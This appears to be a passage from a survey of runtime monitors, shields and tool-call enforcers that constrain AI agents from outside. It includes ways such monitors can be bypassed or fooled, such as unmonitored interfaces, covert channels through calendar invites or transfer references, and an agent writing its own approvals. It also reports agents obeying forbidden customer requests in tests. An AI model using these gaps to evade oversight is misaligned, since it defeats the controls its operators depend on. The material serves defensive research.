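| No file read | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | Terminate the target | Stay |

Suppose the office agent emails a supplier to ask for a missing invoice number, opens customer B's contract and puts the renewal date in the firm's calendar. The email leaves the automaton in its starting state, and opening the contract moves it to "file read". The calendar entry doesn't change the state because it is neither a file read nor a message, so the monitor allows the whole run. If the agent instead opens the contract before it emails the supplier, the automaton is in the "file read" state when the agent tries to send the email, and the monitor terminates the agent before the email is sent.

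This automaton has to store only one fact. The rule against unapproved payments works the same way but needs more memory. The state could be a list of approved invoices with their amounts. Each approval adds an invoice to the list. A payment may go ahead only if it matches an invoice on the list, and that invoice is then removed so that one approval can't cover two payments. The firm can also enforce several rules together by running their automata side by side and terminating the agent when any of them rejects a step.

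### Access, availability and information flow

Schneider tests his conditions on three standard kinds of security rule. One is access control, which limits who may do what to which object. For example, an agent may read contracts but not delete them. Access control meets the conditions because a run breaks the rule when the agent attempts an operation it has no right to, and nothing it does afterwards changes that.

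Rules about information flow, such as the ban on letting B's file affect what the agent tells A, can't be enforced by watching actions alone, because checking them requires comparing several runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the same limit to guardrails for language-model agents.

Availability, meaning that nobody waits forever for a resource, is not a safety property either, because in any unfinished run the person waiting might still get the resource later. A maximum waiting time turns the rule into a safety property, just as a deadline of two working days did for customers' emails. But a monitor still can't enforce it, because the monitor can only stop the agent, and the waiting time keeps increasing after the agent stops. If a customer has been waiting for almost two working days, terminating the agent guarantees that it will miss the deadline.

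Schneider notes that a limit counted in the target's own steps would be enforceable, because a terminated target takes no more steps. Terminating the target would satisfy the rule, but the customer would still get no answer.

So this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) explains further exceptions. One arises when the monitor would break the rule by intervening. Suppose the agent must log out of the bank before it shuts down. If it tries to shut down while still logged in, a monitor that can only shut it down can't prevent the violation.

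Another exception occurs when the monitor can detect a violation only after it is too late to prevent the harm. In the paper's example, a program signals that it has finished with a shared resource, and a service then gives the resource to another program. If the service cannot revoke the first program's access, the monitor can detect that the signal was false only when both programs are using the resource.

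### Holding actions back

Terminating the target is a crude response. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can also suppress an action the target attempts or insert one it did not attempt. They model these monitors as edit automata. They require any monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves runs that already obey the rule.

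Suppose the firm requires an entry in its accounts for every payment, and the agent pays first and writes the entry afterwards. This rule is not a safety property, because the agent can still comply after the payment by writing the entry. A monitor that must allow or block each payment immediately can't enforce the rule. If it allows the payment, the entry may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have complied. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves this for a similar rule, that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment.

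An edit automaton can hold the payment back, report to the agent that it has gone through, and wait. When the agent writes the entry, the automaton releases both actions in their original order. If the agent never writes the entry, no money leaves the account. Databases use much the same method for transactions, which take effect as a whole or not at all.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for a class of rules they call infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run is allowed exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are allowed. In the example, this means the books must balance again and again. The monitor must also be able to work out whether any given finite run is allowed, and the rule must allow doing nothing. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program must eventually carry out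 an audit if it does anything at all.

It does not include everything. Imagine that each payment needs its own entry, and the agent always makes the next payment before recording the last one:

pay₁, pay₂, record₁, pay₃, record₂, pay₄, record₃, …

Every payment eventually gets its entry, so the run is allowed. But once the first payment has been made, the books never balance, and a monitor that waited for them to balance would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues give an example with the same structure, about programs that open and close resources. The monitor could solve the problem by reordering the actions, but then it would not be transparent in the strict sense, which requires reproducing a compliant run exactly.

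A more practical difficulty is that the monitor has to hold back actions while making it appear to the agent that they have happened. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for some actions, since a monitor can't hold back an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. This is a serious restriction for an AI agent, which chooses each action based on what it has just observed. If the monitor holds back a payment and the agent then asks for the bank balance, the monitor has to supply a false figure or reveal that the payment hasn't been made. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) therefore treats the renewal properties as an upper bound on what monitors can enforce.

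### Actions that the monitor can only observe

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) returned to the simpler monitor that can only terminate its target, but dropped the assumption that the monitor can prevent every action. They call an action controllable if the monitor can prevent it. Other actions, such as a clock tick or a failed login, are only observable.

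"Enforceable Security Policies Revisited" compares two rules that are both safety properties. One forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure. The other requires the system to deliver something within three units of time after a request. A monitor can enforce the first rule by watching for failures, counting clock ticks and blocking any login that comes too soon. It can't enforce the second, because the deadline is broken by a clock tick, which the monitor can't prevent.

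Basin and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable if and only if the monitor can prevent every step that would break it, an algorithm can tell, for any finite trace, whether it still has an allowed continuation, and doing nothing is allowed at the start. Schneider's three conditions, by contrast, were necessary but not sufficient.

If a rule is written as a finite-state machine, a program can check whether the rule is enforceable and, if so, build the monitor. The firm could therefore find out that a rule is unenforceable before running any agent. For some more expressive ways of writing rules, no general procedure can do this check.

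The distinction also fits RSS, which regulates a car's response rather than collisions. A car controls its own response but can only observe other cars.

Monitors differ in what they can perform as well as in what they can prevent. Khoury and Hallé combine the two differences in one scheme:

| Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor perform it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
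| Yes | No | Sending an email |
| No | Yes | Adding a delay before a request |
| No | No | A tick of the clock |

A monitor that can perform actions can enforce some deadlines. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a social network application that must delete a user's data by the next clock tick after a request. If the application has not done so, the monitor deletes the data just before the tick. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) introduces EnfGuard, a tool that can issue commands at any time, not only in response to the application it monitors. It accepts rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time.

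The examples in the table could change if the firm connected the monitor differently. For instance, a monitor with its own email account could send customers a standard reply just before the two-day deadline. The manager would have to decide whether "We are looking into your question" counts as an answer. Either way, whether a rule can be enforced depends on its wording and the monitor's connections, and the firm can determine both without examining the model.

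### The price of a stricter rule

If a monitor can't enforce a rule *R*, it may be able to enforce a stricter one, *R′*, that allows only some of the runs in *R*:

R′ ⊆ R

Every run that satisfies *R′* also satisfies *R*. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a substitute of this kind. One example is his ban on sending after reading. If the agent sends nothing after reading a file, it can't pass on the file's contents, provided that messages are the only way for information to get out.

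However, the monitor also blocks harmless runs, those in *R* but not in *R′*. These include much of the office agent's ordinary work. For example, if the agent reads an invoice and then emails the manager for approval, the monitor terminates it for sending the email. In the extreme case, *R′* allows only the empty trace, so the agent obeys the rule but can take no actions.

A better substitute might forbid emails to outsiders after the agent has opened a confidential file. The agent can then still handle ordinary invoices, but somebody has to label the files and keep a list of outsiders, and a missing label could allow a leak. Making a substitute more precise therefore often means recording events in more detail, which creates more chances for mistakes.

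The same trade-off arises when people inspect a program before running it. Hamlen and colleagues consider the requirement that a program eventually finish. No procedure can check this for every program, but an inspector could accept only programs that finish within 100 steps. Every accepted program would meet the requirement, but the inspector would also reject a harmless program that needed 101 steps.

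*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), a paper about the European Union's data protection law, distinguishes between enforceable and transparently enforceable rules. A rule is enforceable if some monitor can ensure compliance, even by preventing all use of the data. It is transparently enforceable if the monitor can ensure compliance by intervening only when a violation would otherwise occur. Transparent enforceability is the more informative standard for anyone who needs the agent to do useful work.

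Monitors can also block too much because they misclassify individual actions. In one of Ray's experiments with a language-model agent, a strict monitor reduced the share of runs with a successful attack from 4.7% to 0.4%. But it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

### What the record has to contain

None of these theorems depends on how the target works. A monitor that enforces a rule on one target will enforce it on any other target connected in the same way, as the bank connection did with the payment rule. Access to the target's code might not even help. Hamlen and colleagues point out that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether it will ever take a forbidden step. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it can wait until the target is about to take the step.

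This is a strong result for rules that leave out the agent's internals, but it assumes that the monitor receives a complete and truthful record of events and that the target cannot tamper with or bypass the monitor. Schneider warns that his two-state automaton prevents messages only if every way of sending one counts as "Send". Some ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and finding them can require a detailed understanding of the program.

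The office agent's tools are the main difficulty, because a calendar invitation, a comment in a shared document and the reference line of a bank transfer can all carry text out of the firm. The firm therefore has to know everything the tools can do, though not how the model chooses between them. If one tool lets the agent write and run its own programs, listing everything the agent could do with it may be very hard.

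A correct rule can be useless if some actions never reach the mechanism that enforces it. Hublet and colleagues describe the 2022 data breach at Optus, an Australian telecommunications company, in which an attacker stole the personal data of roughly a third of the country's population. Optus had an access-control mechanism, but because of a coding error, an old interface open to the internet never called it, so the attacker could retrieve the records through that interface.

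False events are just as dangerous. Hublet and colleagues give the example of a rule against using personal data without consent. Developers have to make sure that the system reports every use of the data and records consent only when a user has given it. The office agent's approvals raise the same problem. If the monitor checks for approvals in a mailbox that the agent can write to, the agent can approve its own payments, and the monitor will allow them even if it works correctly.

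When a monitor can't tell whether an event has occurred, the cautious assumption depends on whether the rule forbids or requires that event. The monitor should count an action that might be a message as one if messages are forbidden, but it should not accept an ambiguous email as a required approval. This caution again blocks some harmless runs.

A monitor cannot detect some events with certainty, because they depend on what a text means. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. The monitor can check the recipient against a list, but it needs a classifier to decide whether the email contains personal information, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

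## How does a shield keep a reinforcement learner safe without knowing how it learns?

A runtime monitor can stop a payment just before the money leaves the bank. With a moving car, the last chance to prevent an accident may come well before it happens. A shield is an enforcement layer designed for such cases. It uses a model of the environment to find and block the actions after which a violation could become unavoidable.

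Researchers have studied shields mostly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its policy to collect more. To find out what works, it has to try actions whose consequences it can't predict, and some of these may do harm. A designer can subtract reward for every crash, but then the agent generally has to crash to learn to avoid crashing. Even a trained agent isn't guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*.

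### A car near a cliff

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a car heading for a cliff to explain why a shield has to plan ahead. In a small version that is easy to solve by hand, the road has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and the cliff is at cell 5. The car's speed is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the agent lowers the speed by one, keeps it the same or raises it by one, and the car then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. The rule is that the car must never reach cell 5.

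At cell 4 with speed 2, the agent can slow the car only to speed 1, and moving one more cell takes it over the edge. The trace contains no violation yet, but no action can prevent one.

Now suppose the car is at cell 2 with speed 2. If the agent keeps its speed, the car arrives at cell 4 with speed 2, so the shield must forbid this, even though the car would still be on the road. Slowing down takes the car to cell 3 with speed 1, where it can stop. The shield must also forbid speeding up from speed 1 at cell 2, because the car would again arrive at cell 4 with speed 2.

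There are 15 combinations of cell and speed, and only one of them is lost. The shield allows the following actions:

| Cell | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Any | Any | Any |
| 2 or 3 | Any | Slow down or keep speed | Slow down |
| 4 | Keep speed | Slow down | Lost |

Only the two restrictions at cell 2 require planning ahead. The others block moves that would take the car straight over the edge.

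A monitor that detects only the fall would let the car reach cell 4 at full speed. Terminating the driving program at that point would not prevent the fall, because the car would keep moving.

### From a rule to a shield

For larger problems, Alshiekh and colleagues give a procedure that a computer can carry out:

1. Write the rule in temporal logic and translate it into an automaton, like those that monitors use.
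2. Describe the environment with a second automaton. This model can be coarse, but it must include every response that the real environment could make.
3. Combine the two into a safety game. The environment chooses what the agent observes next, the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if the rule is broken.
4. Find the winning region, *W*, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
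5. In each state, allow only the actions that are certain to keep the game in *W*.

In symbols, the shield allows the following actions in state *s*:

allowed(s) = {a : every state that can follow a lies in W}

The computer finds *W* by working backwards from the set of states that break the rule. It adds any state from which the environment can force the agent into that set, whatever the agent does, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. The remaining states form *W*. Könighofer and colleagues note that the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the game.

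In the main example of the 2017 paper, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield needs only rough limits on the flow. Up to 2 litres a second can enter while the valve is open, and possibly none will leave. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 litres might flow in before the valve can close again. The computer built the shield from a game with 602 states in less than a second.

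### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions. The agent then chooses from the list, so its learning algorithm must be able to accept one. Several common algorithms have versions that can, according to Könighofer and colleagues.

Alternatively, the shield can act after the agent has chosen, passing on safe actions and replacing unsafe ones. This works with any agent, including one that has finished training, and the agent doesn't need to know about the shield. However, it complicates learning. Suppose the agent tries to keep its speed at cell 2 and the shield slows the car down instead. The designer can either punish the agent for the attempt or give the attempt the reward that slowing down earned. If the attempt is rewarded this way, the agent has no reason to stop making it. Punishment discourages the attempt but doesn't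 guarantee that the agent will stop.

Either way, Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training. An agent's accident-free record with a shield is therefore no evidence that it would be safe without one.

### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the environment behaves as the model allows, every trace follows the rule and the agent always has at least one permitted action. This holds because the agent starts in the winning region, every state there has an action that is certain to keep the agent inside, and the shield permits only such actions. The guaranteed action plays the same role as the proper response in RSS. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent picks from the permitted actions, so it holds for a trained network and for one that chooses at random.

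The shield also provably interferes as little as possible for a given model. Whenever it blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which that action would create a risk that no later choice could remove. A more detailed model might show that the action was harmless.

In the experiments, a simulated car learning to drive around a block still crashed at the end of training if it had no shield. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the agent did best when it ranked three actions and the shield took the highest-ranked safe one, with no penalty for unsafe suggestions. Versions with penalties settled on a longer route.

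The experiment with *Seaquest*, a submarine video game, comes closest to treating the agent as a black box. The agent learned from images of the screen, and the shield changed only actions that would have broken rules about when to surface. The agent scored about as well as before and never broke the rules. But the shield's task was much easier than the agent's, because it read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the game's simulator. A shield for a physical submarine would need sensors to measure them.

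As with the payment rule, an agent can obey the cliff rule by doing nothing. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a shield can at least keep the agent out of states where its goal has become impossible, for example by preventing a drone from draining its battery on the way. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) goes further and enforces some liveness properties by making the agent more likely to choose actions that bring it closer to the goal. This method doesn't require knowledge of the agent's internals, but it does require the probability the agent gives to each action and a map of which states can follow which.

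### What the shield must know about the environment

The designer of a shield can ignore the learner only because the model describes the environment, so changing the model can change which actions the shield must block. Suppose the road to the cliff may be icy, so that a moving car sometimes slides one cell further than its speed. Cell 3 with speed 2 is now lost as well, because even if the car slows down, it might slide over the edge. The shield can therefore never let the agent choose speed 2, because even from cell 0 the car might slide to cell 3 and be lost.

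If the road is dry, this shield slows the car down for no benefit. The opposite mistake is worse. On an icy road, a shield built for a dry one would let the agent speed up from 1 to 2 at cell 1, because on a dry road the car would stop at cell 3. If the car slides to cell 4 instead, it is lost, even though the shield worked as designed.

In the 2017 construction, the agent automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model rules out. This makes sense mathematically, since the shield's guarantee holds only within the model. But after such an event the shield allows every action, just when the agent may most need protection.

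The shield also needs the agent's current state. If it can observe only part of that state, it can track every state consistent with its observations. Suppose the car is at cell 2 and its speed may be 1 or 2. Slowing down is the only action that is safe at both speeds. If the car then appears at cell 3, its speed must have been 2 and is now 1, which leaves only one possible state.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) builds on a 2023 method of this kind, which requires a map of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The number of possible lists of states roughly doubles with each additional state, and even the 15 states of the cliff example have 32,767 non-empty subsets. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the environment into smaller parts, build a shield for each, and pass information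 between the shields when the agent crosses a boundary. They report that this works in environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

**Failed assumptions.** A change in the environment can make the rule impossible to follow. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, a mine pump must run when the water is high and be off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rule is unrealisable, meaning that no strategy can satisfy it.

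Their system watches for violations of its assumptions. When it finds one, it weakens the assumption to fit what happened and checks whether the rule can still be met. If it can't, the system weakens the rule too and builds a new shield. In the mine, it drops the duty to pump while methane is present. A fixed shield that enforced both duties succeeded in every training run but failed in every test run once the assumption no longer held. The adaptive shield succeeded in all of them. Fixed shields also failed in almost every test on a version of *Seaquest* in which oxygen began to run out twice as fast, while the adaptive shield again succeeded every time.

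However, "success" here means following the repaired rule. In the mine, the repair puts avoiding an explosion ahead of avoiding a flood, which seems sensible. In other settings the owner might want to decide which duty to give up, but which one the software drops depends on how the rule was written.

### Rules that allow some risk

A worst-case shield treats a slide that happens once in a million steps the same as one that happens every other step. Designers often prefer to limit the probability of an accident. No single trace can break such a rule, because even an agent that stays within the limit will sometimes have an accident.

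Könighofer and colleagues describe the resulting choice in how to design a shield. For example, an agent takes four steps, and at each one it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk of an accident. The total risk must not exceed 10%, so the agent may take the risky action at most once. A shield could allow any action after which the agent is able to keep the remaining risk low. Könighofer and colleagues favour this approach, but it allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risk at all four steps has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

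The paper acknowledges this problem. A shield with memory could instead track whether the agent had already taken its one permitted risk. According to the paper, such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of past risks that did no harm. Memory would still be enough to enforce the limit in this example, although in other cases even a perfect memory is not enough.

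Heck, Macák and colleagues prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that a shield for a probabilistic rule can't always be both safe and maximally permissive. A shield is safe if it makes every agent comply with the rule's limit on risk, and maximally permissive if it never interferes with an agent that would have complied anyway. The 2017 shield is both when the rule allows no risk. But for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a small environment in which no shield can be both.

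Their counterexample is easiest to picture as two rooms. A fair coin sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a green button, which is harmless, and a red button, which always causes an accident. The probability of an accident must be at most ½. There are four ways to behave:

| Button in room 1 | Button in room 2 | Probability of an accident | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 0 | Yes |
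| Red | Green | ½ | Yes |
| Green | Red | ½ | Yes |
| Red | Red | 1 | No |

Suppose a shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and an agent in room 1 reaches for the red button. If the agent would have pressed green in room 2, it complies with the limit and the shield must not interfere. But the agent might instead be one that presses red in both rooms. The coin toss, the room and the button are the same for both agents, so the shield can't distinguish them and has to let both press red. The same argument applies in room 2, so the shield never stops the agent that always presses red. That agent is certain to have an accident, which contradicts the assumption that the shield is safe.

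The reason is that whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent would do elsewhere. Pressing red in room 1 is within the limit only if the agent would have pressed green in room 2, and the run contains no evidence about that. Heck and colleagues give the same explanation. Better sensors or a longer memory wouldn't help. The proof even gives the shield the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, which an ordinary trace does not contain.

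A shield with access to the agent's entire policy would avoid the problem, because it could calculate the total risk and correct only the noncompliant agents. The missing information is therefore how the agent would behave in situations that did not arise. It need not include the agent's weights, goals or reasoning, since a clerk following the same policy from an instruction book would pose the same problem.

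### Living with the impossibility result

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible on every path it didn't take. In the example, it lets the agent press the red button in either room, so it fails to enforce the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It enforces the limit but blocks the button in both rooms, even for agents that would have complied.

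A third option is to decide in advance where the agent may take risks. For example, a shield could allow the red button in room 1 but never in room 2. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it couldn't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. This shield is saturated, and so is an equally good one that allows red only in room 2. The limit on accidents is no reason to prefer either, so the designer has to choose between them or let the choice depend on the agent's habits.

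In practice, they take the second course and build shields from records of what the agent has tried to do. The method goes through these attempts one at a time and permits each one if the worst-case risk stays within the limit. In a simulated drone-delivery task with a 20% limit on the risk of crashing, an agent that optimised only for reward had a 24% risk. The original kind of shield removed the risk but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. A simpler probabilistic shield, which judges each action separately, allowed every choice and left the risk at 24%. The shield built from records allowed 66% of the choices and kept the risk to 20%. The main drawback is that these shields often needed tens of thousands of recorded choices to become as permissive as they could be.

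The shield can also learn while the agent is in use, but it can update only between runs. If it updated after every step, it could allow red in room 1 on a run that reached room 1, and red in room 2 on a run that reached room 2. Together these decisions would make an accident certain, even though each would look safe by itself.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that, under certain assumptions, enforces a probability limit and still admits every safe policy. This is compatible with the impossibility result because their shield requires more of the agent. The agent starts with a "violation budget" equal to the permitted risk. Whenever it acts, it must also specify what its budget would be in each possible next state, and the average must not exceed its current budget.

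In the two-room example, the agent begins with a budget of ½. Before the coin toss, it could assign a budget of 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, which averages ½. It may then press red in room 1 but must press green in room 2. This assignment also commits the agent to a budget for the room it will not visit, which is the information that Heck and colleagues' shields lack. The shield still doesn't examine how the agent works, but someone has to design the agent so that it can make these commitments.

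### When nobody knows the probabilities

Robust shielding mainly deals with uncertain probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate these by trying each action many times in a simulator. For each probability, they calculate a range that contains the true value with high confidence, then build a shield for the worst values in the range. For instance, if a car never slides in 1,000 trials, their formula gives a 95% range that still extends to a sliding rate of about 0.37%. Covering many probabilities at once requires wider ranges.

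No number of trials can show that a slide is impossible. The designers must either know which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. This again requires knowledge of the environment that the agent's behaviour can't provide.

They tested the method on a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a version of *Pac-Man*. Shields built from single estimates often earned high rewards but broke the safety limit when there was little data. The robust shields stayed within the limit but were overcautious with few samples. In one version of *Pac-Man*, the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more data, the robust shields' rewards came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

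### Drawbacks in practice

In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues, several of whom helped develop shielding, list three drawbacks of the method. The first is that a shield depends on its model. It can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't make the drone's vision system recognise an obstacle, and it can't protect against dangers the model omits.

The second is that shields can slow down learning, although they often speed it up. An agent may understand its task better after seeing what happens in unsafe states. Forbidding all risk can also lead to worse results. In the review's own demonstration, a drone delivers packages between buildings while the wind sometimes pushes it off course. Shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk within 20 steps led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield or a shield that allowed no risk. The shield that allowed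 no risk made the drone take a longer route.

The third drawback is the computing required. Current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but realistic environments may have far more, even after designers remove everything irrelevant to safety.

According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), researchers in reinforcement learning have made little use of shields, partly because of these problems and partly because they lack convenient software. The paper presents a tool that connects shields to standard training programs. If no action meets the risk limit, the tool allows the least risky ones. Users still have to supply the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states.

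Even a correct shield can fail if that function is wrong. If the function returns cell 1 when the car is at cell 2, the shield will let the agent keep its speed at 2, and the car will be lost. Programmers can check such a function fairly easily in a grid world, where they know every state. It would be much harder to write one for an office agent, or to list everything that customers, suppliers and websites might do in response to the agent's actions.

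## Can a rule on tool calls hold whatever a language model does?

A language model only produces text, so by itself it can't pay an invoice or delete a file. A developer turns it into an agent by adding software that reads the text and carries out some of the instructions in it. This software is a convenient place for a firm to apply behavioural rules.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe such an agent as a language model, a set of tools, and a runtime that passes information between them. A run repeats the following steps:

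1. The runtime sends the model a prompt containing the task, the available tools and what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a reply. If the reply contains a tool call, a structured request such as pay(invoice 17, €2,400), the runtime extracts the tool's name and the arguments.
3. The tool carries out the request and may change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance.
4. The runtime adds the tool's output to the prompt and returns to step 1.

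The run ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

The call doesn't affect the firm's money or files until step 3, so a program that checks each call after step 2 can block it in time. Because every call has a fixed format, the program can tell what the agent is about to do without having to interpret prose.

### The payment rule as a formula

In temporal logic, "no payment without prior approval" becomes

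G (pay(i, m) → O approve(i, m))

where *i* is an invoice and *m* an amount. G means "at every step" and O means "now or at some earlier step". The formula therefore requires that whenever the agent pays an amount on an invoice, someone has already approved that amount for that invoice. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use a formula of this form for a company travel rule, under which an agent must check the distance before it books a trip. They also give another way of writing such a rule:

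¬pay(i, m) W approve(i, m)

Here ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". The agent makes no payment until an approval arrives, and none if no approval ever arrives. The two formulas allow the same traces.

Without the variables, approval of one invoice would release the payment of every other. Even with them, the agent could pay the same invoice twice, because an approval remains in the past forever. A second formula prevents this:

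G (pay(i, m) → ¬X F pay(i, m))

X means "at the next step" and F means "then or later", so once the agent has made a payment, it must never make the same one again.

Suppose the office agent reads invoice 17 and immediately tries to pay it. A monitor like the one in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provisionally adds the call to the trace, without a result, and evaluates the formula. It finds no earlier approval for the payment, so it withholds the call from the bank and returns a message naming the missing step. The model receives this message in its next prompt and may then ask the manager for approval. Once the trace contains the approval, the model can repeat the call. The formula now holds, so the monitor lets the payment through and records the bank's response. *SOTERIA* traces the same steps for an airline agent that tries to cancel a reservation before checking whether the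 customer has already flown part of the trip.

The model could also ignore the message and keep requesting the payment. The rule would then hold, but the supplier would not get paid. Anand and colleagues saw something similar with DynaGuard, which uses another language model to judge each call. On one flight-booking task, it blocked dozens of calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly classified them all as needing the user's confirmation.

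### Three enforcers compared

Three recent systems try to enforce rules on tool calls while still helping the agent finish its task. They differ mainly in how early they step in.

Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, checks a call as the model generates it. It passes the trace, the proposed call and the rules to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. If the solver can't find any continuation that satisfies the rules, Agent-C rejects the call. With an open-weight model, it can erase just the rejected part and have the model write something else. Commercial providers don't reveal enough about how their models choose each word, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. Its rules can also refer to records outside the trace, such as which customer placed an order.

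MENTOR is a shield that works out in advance which calls to block, like the shields for reinforcement learning, but it also identifies calls that make progress. When it blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one, and it won't let the agent finish while a duty remains, such as making the booking the user asked for. In one set of experiments, however, it let the agent stop after 25 tool calls even if the agent had not done its duty.

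Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria has the language model write a plan as a small branching program. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the rules and that the agent can't get stuck. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. The agent then uses the plan as a guide, but a monitor still checks every call, because the model may depart from the plan and some plans never pass verification in full.

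| System | What it checks | What it guarantees | Runs without a violation | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Each call as the model generates it | Every run that ends normally follows the formal rules | 93% → 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail) | 77% → 80% |
| MENTOR | Each call's order and arguments, and unfinished duties | It blocks calls that break the formal rules, given correct labels | No separate figure | 34% → 61% (GPT-5.4 mini, airline; all five attempts must succeed) |
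| Soteria | The plan, then each call | It blocks calls that break the formal rules, even if the plan is unverified | 82% → 100% (Claude Opus 4.6, airline) | 52% → 88% |

The arrows run from the agent without enforcement to the agent with it. The rows can't be used to rank the systems because the models, tasks and scoring methods differ. For Agent-C and Soteria, a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

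The theorem for Agent-C excludes runs that end in an error state. For example, the agent may open a file that the rules require it to close, then stop without closing it. Agent-C can detect the unmet requirement but can't make the model meet it. Soteria also checks for unmet requirements at the end of a task.

He and colleagues count violations of the same formulas that their monitor enforces, so their figures of 100% show that the monitor worked but don't test whether the formulas express the airline's policy. MENTOR's scores come from the benchmarks' own evaluators, so mistakes in its formulas can lower them. Its lower scores are therefore more informative about whether the agent followed the original manual.

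Compliance seems to be independent of the model. With Agent-C, all five models in the study reached 100% compliance on the ordinary retail tasks, though their task success ranged from 42% for the small Qwen3-8B to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which a customer tries to get the agent to do something forbidden, such as cancel someone else's order. Sonnet carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks without enforcement and in none of them with Agent-C.

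Task success rose with Soteria, whereas the strict monitor in Ray's experiment reduced it. It rose partly because unguarded agents lose credit for tasks they complete by breaking a rule. In Soteria's airline tests, Claude Opus 4.6 without enforcement completed 64% of the tasks, but only 52% without a violation. Soteria raised the second figure to 88%. Since this is higher than 64%, the plan must also have helped the model with tasks it would otherwise have failed. Soteria's advantage is less certain for smaller models. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 60% of the airline tasks with Soteria and 50% with the best rival system. When He and colleagues repeated the test five times with fewer attempts at planning, the averages were 50.8% and 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With Opus, Soteria costs about 80 cents per airline task, compared with 32 cents for the unguarded agent.

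### When a language model writes or applies the rule

A monitor enforces formulas, but firms write their policies in ordinary language. All three research groups used language models to help translate these policies into formulas, so a model's mistake can end up in the rule.

For Soteria, a model drafted the formulas and people compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours and produced 24 to 41 formulas for each of three benchmarks. Even so, He and colleagues later audited the results and found wrong and missing formulas.

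Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy. An agent using these rules scored the same on the ordinary retail tasks as one using the handwritten rules. But an example in the paper suggests that the two sets offer different protection. The handwritten rule lets the agent open a customer's profile only if that customer has identified themselves. Claude's version accepts any user ID once any customer has identified themselves. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct, and other rules may cover this gap. A test with only honest customers would probably not reveal the gap.

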